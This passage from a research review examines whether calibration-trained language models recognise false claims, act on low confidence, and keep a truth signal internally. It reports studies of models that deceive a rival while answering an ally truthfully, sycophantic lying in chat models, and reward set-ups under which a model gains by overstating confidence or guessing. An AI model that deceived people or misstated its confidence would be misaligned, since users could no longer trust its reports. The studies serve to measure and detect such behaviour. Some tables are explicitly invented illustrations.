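RLVR's totals exceeded 1 by more, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that RLVR is worse at recognising when one answer rules out another. RLVR states nearly full confidence every time, so its total is roughly the number of different answers it gives. With three answers at 0.95, the total is 2.85. A model that gave each answer a flat 0.62 would total 1.86, much closer to 1, without being any better at recognising the conflict. Any model that gives the same answer every time passes automatically.

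A question-only forecaster could also produce totals near 1, because hard questions tend to draw more distinct answers and deserve lower confidence. If it gave two answers to one question 0.5 each and four answers to a harder question 0.25 each, both totals would be exactly 1, even though it gave every answer to the same question equal confidence. The clustering on HotpotQA is therefore good evidence of consistency, but RLCR's confidence also changes with the solution, which is stronger evidence against a question-only forecaster.

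Asking about each label separately can reveal inflated probabilities that a single combined question would not show. When Li and colleagues had Jev choose among the three labels in one question, its probabilities always added up to 1. When they asked about each label separately, the total averaged 1.14 and exceeded 1 on 159 of 160 items. The average probability per label was 0.38, but it should have been one third, because exactly one of the three labels applies.

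### Training on several answers at once

Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, extend RLCR so that a model gives several different answers in one response, each with its own confidence. They trained Qwen3-8B to give three. The model's reward is the number of correct answers minus the average of the three Brier penalties. For questions with one correct answer, the model must also keep its total confidence at or below 1 to earn its formatting reward.

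So the model learns to keep the total within the limit, but this doesn't necessarily mean it understands why the answers exclude one another. Because it writes all three confidences together, it can choose numbers that fit the limit, much as Jev's probabilities add up when Jev sees every label at once. The researchers do not report whether the confidences would still stay within the limit if the model rated each answer separately.

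A total of 1 is also too high when the correct answer may not be on the list. Puri and colleagues tested the method on HotpotQA questions with one or both of the necessary paragraphs missing, where the model's three answers included the correct one only 27 percent of the time. A well-calibrated model's confidences in the three answers would therefore add up to 0.27 on average, but they strongly tended to add up to 1, even after training.

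The reward favours lower totals. If each answer has a 9 percent chance of being correct, stating 0.33 for each gives an expected Brier penalty of about 0.14, compared with 0.08 for stating 0.09. Some totals must have been well below 1, since the published calibration error for whole sets of answers, 0.44, implies an average total of at most about 0.71, which is still far above 0.27.

The model's confidence in its first answer was also less well calibrated. On these questions its ECE was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for ordinary RLCR, and its Brier score was 0.22, compared with 0.16. The method did better on medical cases where several diagnoses could count as correct, with an ECE of 0.01 for the first diagnosis, compared with 0.02 for ordinary RLCR.

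In a published medical example, the model gave confidences of 0.40 to tuberculosis, 0.30 to pneumonia and 0.30 to bronchitis. These add up to 1, although the task did not require them to. The model may have been dividing a fixed amount of confidence among the diagnoses instead of judging each one separately.

Puri and colleagues do not compare the totals with ordinary RLCR's, because repeated attempts often produce duplicates. Their method makes totals above 1 rare by design, but the total is not yet a reliable guide to whether any of the answers is true.

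### Why one test is not enough

A model can pass any one of these tests without being able to recognise falsehoods. The table shows how six hypothetical models would score when asked about the capital of Australia. The swap column gives the drop in confidence from Canberra to Sydney. The negation column gives the sum of the model's confidence in Canberra and in "not Canberra", and the last column gives the sum for Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne.

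| Model | Canberra | Not Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Swap | Negation | Rival answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises the false claims | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| States 0.6 for everything | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 1.20 | 1.80 |
| States 0.5 for everything | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| States 0.3 for everything | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
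| Believes that Sydney is the capital | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.03 | −0.85 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Tends to agree with any statement | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.30 | 1.60 |

The model that always outputs 0.5 passes the negation test, and the one that always outputs 0.3 passes the rival-answers test. The model that wrongly favours Sydney passes both because its confidences are consistent with each other. All three fail when the answer is swapped. The model that tends to agree does fairly well on the swap and fails only when researchers add up its confidences.

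Other researchers could afford to run all three tests together on RLCR. Li and colleagues' 3,360 requests to Jev cost about eight US cents in total, and Damani and colleagues have made their trained models public.

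## Does a low confidence score change what the model does next?

The RLCR model named "Dr. David W. Schiedek" instead of Annick Bricaud as the winner of the 2018 Jerlov Award. Its reasoning contained no candidates, only a note that it would need to look up the winner. The model gave the answer a confidence of 0.25 and wrote in its analysis that the Oceanography Society may not have given the award that year, but it did not change the answer.

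### Why the answer stands

The training set-up encourages this. Damani and colleagues reward the model for writing its reasoning, answer, analysis and confidence in that order, so its doubts come after it has committed to an answer. The reward for the content depends only on the marked answer and confidence number. At confidence 0.25, it would have been the same even if the analysis had rejected Schiedek and named Bricaud.

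The prompt also discourages the model from revising its answer. The long prompt used for HotpotQA tells the model to point out where its thinking could be wrong, but not to suggest fixes. It adds that uncertainties might differ from errors, since a question may be ambiguous. The model should mention other approaches that could lead to a different answer, but the format has no place for it to adopt one. The shorter prompt for mathematics omits these instructions but keeps the same order.

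The reward doesn't favour declining to answer either. A model that writes "I don't know" with confidence 0 gets a reward of 0, while a guess with chance p of being right, stated with confidence p, gets p² on average. On SimpleQA, where RLCR is right about 12 percent of the time, a guess at confidence 0.12 would average about 0.014, slightly more than the model would get for admitting ignorance. In testing, if a model leaves out its answer, the program adds a line that prompts it for one.

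None of this shows that RLCR makes a model less willing to withdraw a claim. Withdrawals don't affect the reward, and the published results don't include a count of them.

### Three rates to measure

Researchers would need to measure how often a model withdraws an answer it has given a low confidence score, corrects it when it has the chance, and avoids relying on it in a later step.

1. Have the model answer 1,000 questions and state its confidence. Select the answers with confidence of 0.2 or less, and a comparison group with confidence of 0.8 or more.
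2. Ask for a final reply to the user, and say that the model may keep its answer, withdraw it or replace it. Run a second version without this invitation to see what the model does unprompted.
3. Return to the original answer and set a task that depends on it, such as drafting a letter of congratulation to the award's winner. Count the letters that address the named person without any warning.
4. Repeat everything with the same model from before calibration training.

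The table shows invented results for a model whose accuracy and confidence scores stay the same. The model gives low confidence to 200 answers, 180 of which are wrong, and high confidence to 400.

| Rate | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Low-rated answers withdrawn or replaced | 90 of 200 (45%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| High-rated answers withdrawn or replaced | 8 of 400 (2%) | 8 of 400 (2%) |
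| Low-rated wrong answers replaced with the right one | 27 of 180 (15%) | 9 of 180 (5%) |
| Later tasks that rely on a low-rated answer without warning | 60 of 200 (30%) | 150 of 200 (75%) |

ECE, the Brier score and AUROC would be identical in both columns. The test needs the high-rated group because a model that withdrew everything would otherwise look excellent. Real training would change which answers fall into each group, so researchers should also give both versions of the model the same set of wrong answers. In some runs, they should tell the model what the consequences of a mistake would be, because relying on an unlikely claim can be reasonable when those consequences are minor.

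### Do models withdraw answers they have reason to reject?

*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (Yang and Jia, 2025) tested whether models take back false answers unprompted. It used three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, including the instruction-tuned version of the Qwen model that RLCR started from. One set of questions asks for a person who meets two conditions, such as a politician born in New York City, and another asks for the child of a lesser-known parent.

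If a model answered "Hillary Clinton" to the question about New York, the researchers asked it separately where she was born. They kept a wrong answer only if the model's replies to these separate questions contradicted it, so the model had the knowledge to spot the mistake. They then gave the model the question and its wrong answer, let it continue writing, and had a larger model judge whether it took the answer back.

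| Model | Wrong answers withdrawn, two conditions | Withdrawals that were justified | Wrong answers withdrawn, celebrity's child | Withdrawals that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26% | 90% | 15% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11% | 88% | 3% | 97% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 13% | 99% | 2% | 88% |

When the models withdrew an answer, it was usually wrong, but they seldom withdrew one, partly because they often stopped writing once they had answered. On the two-condition questions, Llama ended its reply immediately after the answer 74 percent of the time. Adding the word "is" after the answer to keep the reply going raised the share of wrong answers it withdrew from 26 to 57 percent. The added word made no difference on the celebrity questions, so getting a model to keep writing is not always enough.

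Yang and Jia also found a direction in the models' activations that separates correct answers from incorrect ones on other datasets. Shifting the activations towards "incorrect" made the models withdraw more than 70 percent of their answers, including correct ones, and shifting them the other way almost eliminated withdrawals. This signal predicted withdrawal much better than general uncertainty did. That fits the view that rejecting a claim involves more than being unsure of it, though on the graded view the signal could simply be a better measure of the model's real confidence.

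Training can teach a model to withdraw wrong answers. Yang and Jia fine-tuned Llama on examples that followed each answer with a statement of whether it was correct. On new questions of the same kinds, the model then withdrew 85 percent of its wrong answers in the two-condition set and 90 percent in the celebrity set. The share of its withdrawals that were justified fell from 90 to 78 percent in the two-condition set and rose from 77 to 90 percent in the celebrity set.

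The models in these experiments were not asked to state their confidence, so the results don't show whether models withdraw the answers they rate low. The experiments also left out reasoning models, which often stop to reconsider. RLCR trains models to reason before they answer, so their withdrawal rates could be quite different.

### When the model has to decide

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) compared models' confidence with a later decision. A model first answered a question and rated its confidence, with no indication that another step would follow. It then saw its answer again and chose whether to show it to a fictional user or reply "I don't know". The main experiment used four models without extended reasoning on a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA and on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions.

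The share of answers withheld ranged from 6 to 83 percent across models. On both datasets, every model withheld a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones, but the gap was only 3 to 22 percentage points.

Stated confidence predicted these decisions better than it predicted correctness. When models chose from ten labelled confidence levels, the AUROC was typically 0.13 higher for the decision than for correctness. When they gave a number from 0 to 100, it was typically 0.20 higher. The probability that the model assigned to its chosen option predicted both about equally well.

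One explanation is that the model withholds every answer below a fixed confidence. Confidence would then predict the decision to withhold better than it predicted correctness, even if it reflected only the evidence for an answer. Kumaran tested this by removing the part of stated confidence that the option probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the decision but barely predicted correctness. He concludes that stated confidence largely expresses the model's readiness to stand by an answer. He found the same pattern in four reasoning models.

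So a low score can go with a change in behaviour, at least when the model has a separate chance to reconsider. The experiment is worth repeating after calibration training, which trains the model's stated confidence to track whether its answers are correct. If the model's tendency to keep its answers did not change along with its stated confidence, low confidence would predict its errors better but its actions less well.

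Models do much worse when they have to weigh the penalty for a mistake while answering. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) offered models 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty of λ for a wrong answer. Answering with confidence q has an expected score of q − λ(1 − q), which is positive only when q is above λ/(1 + λ). Answering is therefore worthwhile only at confidence above 0.91 when the penalty is 10, and above 0.99 when it is 100.

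The models almost never abstained at penalties ranging from 0.1 to 100, even on the very hard questions of the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam. At penalties of 10 or more, the ten models made the decision their own confidence implied on 12 to 62 percent of that benchmark's questions. GPT-5-mini, for example, had an average confidence of 0.67, far too low to justify answering, and made the matching decision only 26 percent of the time. Explicitly telling models to base the decision on their confidence changed almost nothing.

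A model that always answers can raise its matching rate just by claiming more confidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest rate, 62 percent, but its average confidence was 0.85 and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.73. A test of whether a model acts on its confidence therefore has to report calibration too.

The results may contrast with Kumaran's because his models reviewed a finished answer in a separate step, though the questions and prompts also differed. Neither study used models trained with RLCR or Rewarding Doubt.

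### Rewards for declining to answer

A more direct approach is to reward the model's decision about whether to answer. In their work on behaviourally calibrated training, Wu and colleagues tried this before settling on the confidence reward. They put a threshold t in each prompt and told the model to answer only if its confidence exceeded t. A correct answer scored 1, "I don't know" scored 0, and a wrong answer scored −t/(1 − t). With t at 0.75, a wrong answer scored −3.

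After training with random thresholds, the share of competition mathematics questions the model declined hardly depended on the threshold. It declined too often even at t = 0, where wrong answers carried no penalty, and was often less accurate there than a model trained the ordinary way. At the strictest setting it was still overconfident. Wu and colleagues think the random thresholds made the reward too noisy for the model to learn a consistent strategy.

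The model states a confidence, and a rule compares it with a threshold to decide whether the model answers. Averaging the resulting reward over all thresholds gives the RLCR reward. The reward is therefore derived from decisions about whether to answer, but the model no longer makes those decisions.

Abstention rewards leave the decision with the model. Damani and colleagues compared RLCR with one such scheme, which pays 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. A model maximises this reward by abstaining whenever its chance of being right is below 0.5. On HotpotQA, the results were these:

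| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention reward | 62.1% | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 |

RLCR is clearly better at stating confidence. But the abstention-trained model had never learned to give a confidence number, and the test prompt included an instruction never to abstain. The comparison therefore doesn't show how often that model would have declined questions it was going to get wrong, or whether RLCR would have declined any.

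According to the paper, the abstention reward teaches a model only whether its chance of success is above or below one cut-off. It may also stop the model from attempting hard questions and so from learning to solve them. The paper reasonably recommends such rewards when the main aim is to teach abstention. Even then, a model could learn to say "I don't know" without ever telling a user that a claim is false.

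### Scoring the decisions that confidence supports

A separate team, Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, kept the idea of thresholds but used it for evaluation. The Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS) imagines users with every threshold from 0 to 1, each of whom accepts an answer if its confidence q reaches their threshold t. The user gains 1 from a correct answer, loses t/(1 − t) from a wrong one, and gets 0 by declining. Averaged over all thresholds, the score is

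q for a correct answer
q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong answer.

The scoring rule is proper, so the model gets the best expected score by reporting its confidence honestly. The wrong name for the Jerlov winner, given at confidence 0.25, scores −0.04. It would have scored −1.40 at 0.9 and −3.62 at 0.99. The score for a wrong answer falls without limit as confidence approaches 1.

Tan and colleagues include the same formula among the training rewards they studied, and prove that a model can't increase this reward by deliberately answering wrongly. They also prove that all such rewards, apart from fixed bonuses, can be written as a weighted average over thresholds. BAS gives every threshold equal weight. RLCR gives a threshold t a weight of 2(1 − t), which falls to zero for the strictest users. The penalty for a fully confident mistake is therefore only 1 under RLCR but unlimited under BAS.

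Models that score alike on the usual metrics can differ widely on BAS. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Medium had almost the same ECE, 0.681 and 0.688, and ranked their answers about equally well. But Llama's BAS was −2.97 and Mistral's was −1.26, because Llama made more of its mistakes at confidence close to 1. All twelve models tested scored below 0 on SimpleQA, so a user with a random threshold would have done better on average by ignoring them.

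Adjusting Llama's confidences afterwards, using a separate set of marked answers, reduced its ECE from 0.681 to 0.015. But its BAS rose only to 0.02, barely above the score for never accepting an answer. The adjusted confidences reflected the model's low accuracy but did little to identify the answers worth using.

BAS is closer to measuring decisions than the other metrics are, but its decisions are hypothetical, because the evaluator makes them by applying each threshold to the model's stated confidence. A model that rates "Sydney is the capital of Australia" at 0.05 and then plans a trip as if it were true gets the same BAS as one that gives the same rating and corrects the mistake. A forecaster that gave every answer the same confidence and matched RLCR's 62 percent accuracy on HotpotQA could have a respectable BAS of 0.25.

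### Can a user apply the threshold instead?

For single answers, calibration training can be useful even if the model doesn't act on its confidence, because a user or a program can. For example, a program could withhold the Jerlov answer from anyone who requires confidence above 0.25. Under the penalty rule that Wang and colleagues use, these are people for whom a wrong name does more than a third as much harm as the right name does good.

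Wang and colleagues tested the idea by replacing the models' decisions on Humanity's Last Exam with the rule. At high penalties, all ten models scored better. GPT-5-nano's penalty-adjusted score rose from −0.69 to almost exactly 0. But every model's score stayed below 0, the score for never answering, because too many wrong answers still had high confidence. Better calibration should reduce these losses, so this supports training like RLCR's as long as something outside the model enforces the cut-off.

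Applying a cut-off to the confidence score works for a single answer because the answer has one score and can be withheld before anyone uses it. In long reasoning, the model has already relied on many claims by the time it states its confidence. One of RLCR's mathematics samples concerns five friends who watched some films together and others separately. The model counted 71 different films instead of 63 because it wrongly assumed it had already removed the duplicates for films that smaller groups watched together. In its analysis, the model discussed an ambiguous phrase in the question but missed this error, and it stated a confidence of 0.6. A cut-off above 0.6 would have withheld the answer, but it would not have located the bad step or produced 63.

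Wu and colleagues extended their method to individual claims within a solution. They could not replace a doubtful step with "I don't know" because later steps may depend on it, so they highlight it instead. This warns the reader, but the solution still rests on the doubtful claim. They also exclude the model's private reasoning, where confidence is hard to define. For example, when a step correctly identifies an earlier mistake, confidence may be high that the mistake is real and therefore low that the solution is correct.

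A model that withdraws a mistaken claim during its reasoning can still reach the right answer, which a cut-off applied to the final answer cannot make it do. Yang and Jia took cases in which Llama had made an intermediate mistake on a school mathematics problem, and shifted the model's activations towards "incorrect" at that point. In 20 percent of these cases, the model took back the mistake and went on to reach the right answer.

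The reply is weakest when a model acts during a task, as an agent does when it searches, books or writes files. To prevent a trip to the wrong city, a program would need the model's confidence in "Sydney is the capital" before the agent booked the hotel, and a record that the booking depended on that claim. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) applies BAS to whole agent runs and reports large negative scores for stated confidence, because it was close to the maximum on runs that failed. A cut-off would have let those runs through. Even an accurate confidence score for the finished run would come too late to prevent the booking.

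## Do the model's internal states still separate true from false?

A model that rates "Sydney is the capital of Australia" at 0.05 and books a hotel there may have lost the distinction between true and false claims, or it may still have it but fail to use it. We can't tell which from behaviour alone, so researchers train probes on the model's activations, the numbers each layer computes as the model reads a text.

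### How a probe works

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) uses a typical recipe. The researchers give a model statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", each labelled true or false, and record the activations at the last token in one layer. They train the probe on 70 percent of the statements and test it on the rest. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

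p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·h))

Here h is the list of activations, with their average subtracted, and w is the list of weights. Training adjusts the weights to make the probability p high for true statements and low for false ones. The weights define a direction, and p depends only on how far the activations lie along it.

A probe can disagree with the confidence a model states. Suppose a model had only two activations, and the second alone determined its stated confidence. If "Canberra" produced (2, 1) and "Sydney" produced (−2, 1), the model would state the same confidence in both, but a probe with weights (1, 0) would give Canberra 0.88 and Sydney 0.12. Something like this happens in real models. *Not One Belief* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) found that the direction that predicts a model's accuracy is nearly perpendicular to the direction behind its stated confidence.

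Conversely, stated confidence could separate right answers from wrong ones where a linear probe found nothing. The probe misses information that the activations encode nonlinearly. It also misses doubts that arise only later, for example while the model writes an analysis of its answer.

What a probe detects depends largely on its training labels. A truth probe is trained on statements supplied to the model and labelled true or false, while a correctness probe is trained on the model's own answers, labelled by the answer key. Most studies of confidence use correctness probes, which could succeed just by detecting hard questions.

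### The first truth probes and their critics

Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier to distinguish true statements from false ones using a model's activations. Burns and colleagues found a similar signal without labels, and Marks and Tegmark reported that a linear boundary separates true statements from false ones. These results encouraged the idea that models often represent the truth internally even when they write something false.

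Negation is one difficulty. A probe trained only on affirmative statements might learn that "Riga" and "Latvia" belong together, and so label both "Riga is in Latvia" and "Riga is not in Latvia" true. Levinstein and Herrmann argued that probes fail across negation. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) questions that claim, and its experiments with Llama-3.1-8B show that probes trained on plain factual statements can also classify answers to questions. On one exam dataset, whether the examples earlier in the prompt had right or wrong answers made almost no difference.

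Probes can also fail on unfamiliar topics. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) points out that earlier researchers trained their probes on one or a few datasets and tested them on similar ones, so the probes may have learned quirks of those datasets. This may be why the probe that rivalled Rewarding Doubt on trivia questions fell almost to chance on commonsense and medical ones.

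A probe may also detect something that merely correlates with truth. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) gives the example of how widely a statement is believed. A probe that measured popularity would do well on most statements, but it might classify "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as true because many people believe it. Conversation can also affect a probe's output. *Not One Belief* trained a probe on a model's first answers and tracked its output after the user's next message. In Qwen2.5-7B, the output moved with the answer the model kept, which suggests that the probe partly measured the model's commitment to an answer.

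A probe may instead measure likelihood. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compared a probe with the probabilities a model stated in its forecasts. The two ranked the forecasts about equally well (AUROC 0.756 for the probe and 0.758 for the stated probabilities), but the probe was better calibrated (ECE 0.044 against 0.093). The model had no access to the outcomes, so the probe can only have measured how likely they were. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) found that when probes beat a model's outputs, the reason is often better calibration on uncertain answers, and not necessarily that the probes identify more answers as correct with high confidence. A probe can therefore outperform a model's own statements without detecting hidden knowledge of the truth.

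### Is there a signal before calibration training?

Bani-Harouni and colleagues cite Azaria and Mitchell's work to explain why Rewarding Doubt succeeds. They think the untrained model's activations already contain information about truth, but the model has difficulty using it when stating confidence. Their own probes support the claim that the activations contain this information. The table gives AUROC on TriviaQA.

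| Model | Stated confidence before training | Probe | Stated confidence after Rewarding Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.56 | 0.87 | 0.86 |

The probes separate right answers from wrong ones far better than the untrained models' stated confidence does. After training, stated confidence separates them as well as the probe does, or better. The comparison is inexact because the methods scored different sets of answers. For Qwen-2.5-3B, 25 percent of the answers the probe scored were correct, compared with 42 percent for Rewarding Doubt.

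Damani and colleagues had much less success with a probe on their RLVR model. The probe's AUROC was 0.55 on HotpotQA, 0.53 on the six new datasets and 0.65 on mathematics. The separate classifier, which was given the same HotpotQA solutions as text, reached 0.66, and the probability of the answer's words reached 0.72. The model's output therefore contained evidence that the probe did not detect.

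The choice of layer may be part of the reason. Damani and colleagues used the final layer. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) probed every depth of two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B, and found that probes worked best about 60 to 65 percent of the way through. On new datasets, the probes did worse in layers closer to the output. The tasks also differed, because HotpotQA requires reading supplied paragraphs, while Xi and colleagues tested recall. RLVR may also have weakened the signal. A probe on the base model would have helped to check this, but the main results don't include one.

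Xi and colleagues trained their probe on 10,000 TriviaQA questions, reading the activations after the model's reasoning and just before its answer. These are the ECE figures for Qwen3-14B:

| Dataset | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| Natural Questions | 44.0% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 6.6% | 0.661 | 0.075 |

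On EntityQuestions, the probe's Brier score was 0.097, about half the 0.196 from always predicting the actual accuracy on that dataset. The result is impressive because accuracy there is so far from the 72.9 percent on the training dataset.

However, the probe was much worse at comparing answers to the same question, with a within-question AUROC of 0.650 on Qwen and 0.637 on Ministral. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score from several attempts worked about as well as choosing the most common answer. Xi and colleagues conclude that the probe mainly detects which questions the model tends to answer correctly. A strong correctness probe is therefore fairly weak evidence that the model's internal states separate true from false answers to the same question, such as "Canberra" and "Sydney" for the capital of Australia.

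### What calibration training changes inside the model

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, compared a model's activations before and after calibration training. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the RLCR reward. Accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5 to 35.8 percent, while ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166. A constant forecaster with the same accuracy would score 0.230, so the model had learned to distinguish between its answers. Its confidence in its wrong answers changed dramatically:

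| Confidence in a wrong answer | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.7 | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Above 0.5, up to 0.7 | 3.8% | 31.0% |
| Above 0.3, up to 0.5 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Above 0.1, up to 0.3 | 2.7% | 31.8% |
| 0.1 or less | 4.7% | 33.2% |

In another table in the paper, the share of errors with confidence above 0.5 after training is only 3.5 percent, perhaps because many errors had a confidence of exactly 0.5. Either way, the model gave very low confidence to a third of its errors, about seven times the share before training. This is evidence that calibration training does not make clear low ratings disappear.

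Guo and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, to examine the activations at the point where the model writes its confidence. Before training, the final-layer activations formed a diffuse cloud. After training, they lay along a smooth axis from low to high confidence, with low-confidence errors towards one end and correct answers towards the other.

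The researchers also measured how similar the two models' activations were, layer by layer, with centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA compares the pattern of similarities between examples in one model with the pattern in the other, and a score of 1 means the patterns match. The score stayed close to 1 in every layer. They conclude that training sharpened a confidence structure the model already had. The later layers changed substantially in a second model, which they trained to write an uncertainty marker in the middle of its reasoning, although the weights of both trained models had moved by similar amounts.

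Neither measurement shows whether the activations still separate true from false. The model computes its confidence number from the final-layer activations, so once it states a wide range of numbers, we should expect those activations to be ordered by confidence. CKA gives most weight to the directions along which activations vary most. Suppose one direction accounts for 99 percent of the variation and an independent truth direction for the remaining 1 percent. If training erased the truth direction, the standard linear version of CKA would still be above 0.999.

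Guo and colleagues also replaced activations at single positions to see where they mattered. Replacing them at random points in the reasoning had more effect than replacing them at the confidence number, which had almost none. They treat this as suggestive evidence that the model forms its confidence gradually while it reasons. If so, a search for a truth signal should cover the reasoning and the claim itself as well as the final number.

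Their results also suggest that confidence became more closely tied to the question. Across repeated attempts at a question, the standard deviation of stated confidence fell from 0.121 to 0.062, while the correlation between confidence and the share of attempts that succeeded rose from 0.18 to 0.52. Stable confidence is desirable when every attempt gives the same answer, but if the answers differ, a model that recognised the false ones should be less confident in them.

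### Teaching a model to state what the probe reads

Xi and colleagues used their probe to train the model's stated confidence. They sampled 20 responses to each trivia question and replaced the confidence in each with the probe's estimate. Another model then selected responses whose wording fitted the new number. Finally, they fine-tuned the base version of the original model on 10,000 of these responses, using ordinary supervised training with no calibration reward.

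On three new datasets, Qwen3-14B's average ECE fell from 0.542 to 0.113 and its AUROC rose from 0.715 to 0.783. Ministral's ECE fell from 0.634 to 0.140. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen on its own responses without replacing the numbers, ECE was still 0.522, so the improvement came from the probe's estimates.

One training example asks which British city was the first to be a European City of Culture, in 1990. The model had answered "York" with a confidence of 85 out of 100, but the correct answer is Glasgow. The probe scored this answer at 66, so the researchers changed 85 to 66 and kept the answer. The new number is better, but the example still teaches the model to state that a false claim is more likely true than false.

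One variant gives every response to a question the same confidence, the average of the probe's estimates for that question. If the model answered "York" in one attempt and "Glasgow" in another, both would get that average. This variant lowered ECE on the new datasets further than the original did, to 0.099 for Qwen and 0.089 for Ministral, and raised AUROC slightly. Removing the differences between answers to the same question therefore did not worsen the usual metrics.

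The probe also missed consistent mistakes. Xi and colleagues asked Qwen exam questions with the options in four different orders. When the model chose the same wrong answer every time, the probe's average estimate of correctness was 0.67, and the other sources of confidence were all between 0.65 and 0.89. A separate signal for falsity would be most valuable in these cases. The result doesn't show that Qwen lacks one, because a correctness probe may not detect such a signal even if it exists.

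### Why a confidence axis is not enough

Suppose a model's activations contain an axis that perfectly orders answers by their chance of being marked correct. "Sydney" and the claim about Napoleon's 9,412 meals would both lie near the bottom, although the model should deny only the first. Telling them apart requires further information, such as the separate signal for "neither true nor false" that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad looked for in ordinary models.

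On the graded view, the model's confidences in rival answers could supply this information. The axis would then be enough if it rates the particular claim and puts the claim's denial at the opposite end. The published analyses of calibration-trained models do not test either condition on statements supplied to the model.

The axis could also track the answer key rather than the truth. The two agree wherever the key is right, so a probe trained on those examples could be detecting either one.

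A failed probe doesn't prove that a model has lost the distinction between true and false. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) studied models that answered an ally truthfully but often deceived a rival. In conversations with the ally, the truth always matched the model's behaviour, so a probe trained on them could have learned to track either one. On conversations with the rival, the probe's readings could be reversed, even though the truth was still recoverable from the activations. This also happened in models that the researchers had trained with rewards.

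### The before-and-after comparison

A direct test would apply the same truth probes to three versions of one model: the original, one trained with RLVR, and one trained with a calibration reward (RLCR). RLCR also rewards correct answers, so without the RLVR version we couldn't tell whether a change came from the calibration reward or from reinforcement learning in general. Both trained versions should use the same questions and the same amount of training, and each should be trained several times to show how much results vary by chance.

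All three versions would read the same statements, some true, some false and some unverifiable, along with a negated form of each. The set should include popular misconceptions and surprising truths, so that a probe that detects only common belief would fail. It should also include topics that were not in the probe's training data. The unverifiable statements should be about familiar people and places as well as invented ones, so that strange names don't show which statements are unverifiable.

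Researchers would train a probe on the original model and apply it unchanged to the other two, then train a new probe on each version. A failure of the unchanged probe might only mean that the truth direction had moved. The main possible results for true and false statements are these:

| Original probe on the calibration-trained model | New probe on the calibration-trained model | New probe on the RLVR model | Likely explanation |
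|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Works | The separation survived |
| Fails | Works | Works | The separation moved |
| Fails | Fails | Works | The calibration reward weakened it |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | Reinforcement learning in general weakened it |

A second test would separate false statements from unverifiable ones, since a model could keep the first distinction and lose the second.

Newly trained probes can also mislead. *The Truth Was Never Gone* compared prompts under which a model deceived its rival almost equally often. Training a new probe for each prompt made the model look different from one prompt to the next. With a single probe for all the prompts, the typical difference in AUROC was only 0.025, though the largest was 0.124. A small drop in AUROC after calibration training could therefore come from the new probe rather than from a change in the model.

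No published study seems to have made this three-way comparison, though new work on the subject is coming out quickly. The before-and-after analysis by Guo and colleagues comes close, but it examined activations during the model's own answers and did not include an RLVR version of the model.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compared truth probes in base models and in the chat models trained from them. In Llama models of three sizes, probes transferred between sycophantic lying, in which a model tells users what they want to hear, and other kinds of untruth much better in the base models than in the chat models. In the chat models, probes trained on the other kinds detected sycophantic lying hardly better than chance. The chat models still represented whether they were being sycophantic, but along a separate direction. So training can rearrange how a model represents truth without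 erasing it. But chat training combines many changes, so we can't infer from this experiment what a calibration reward would do.
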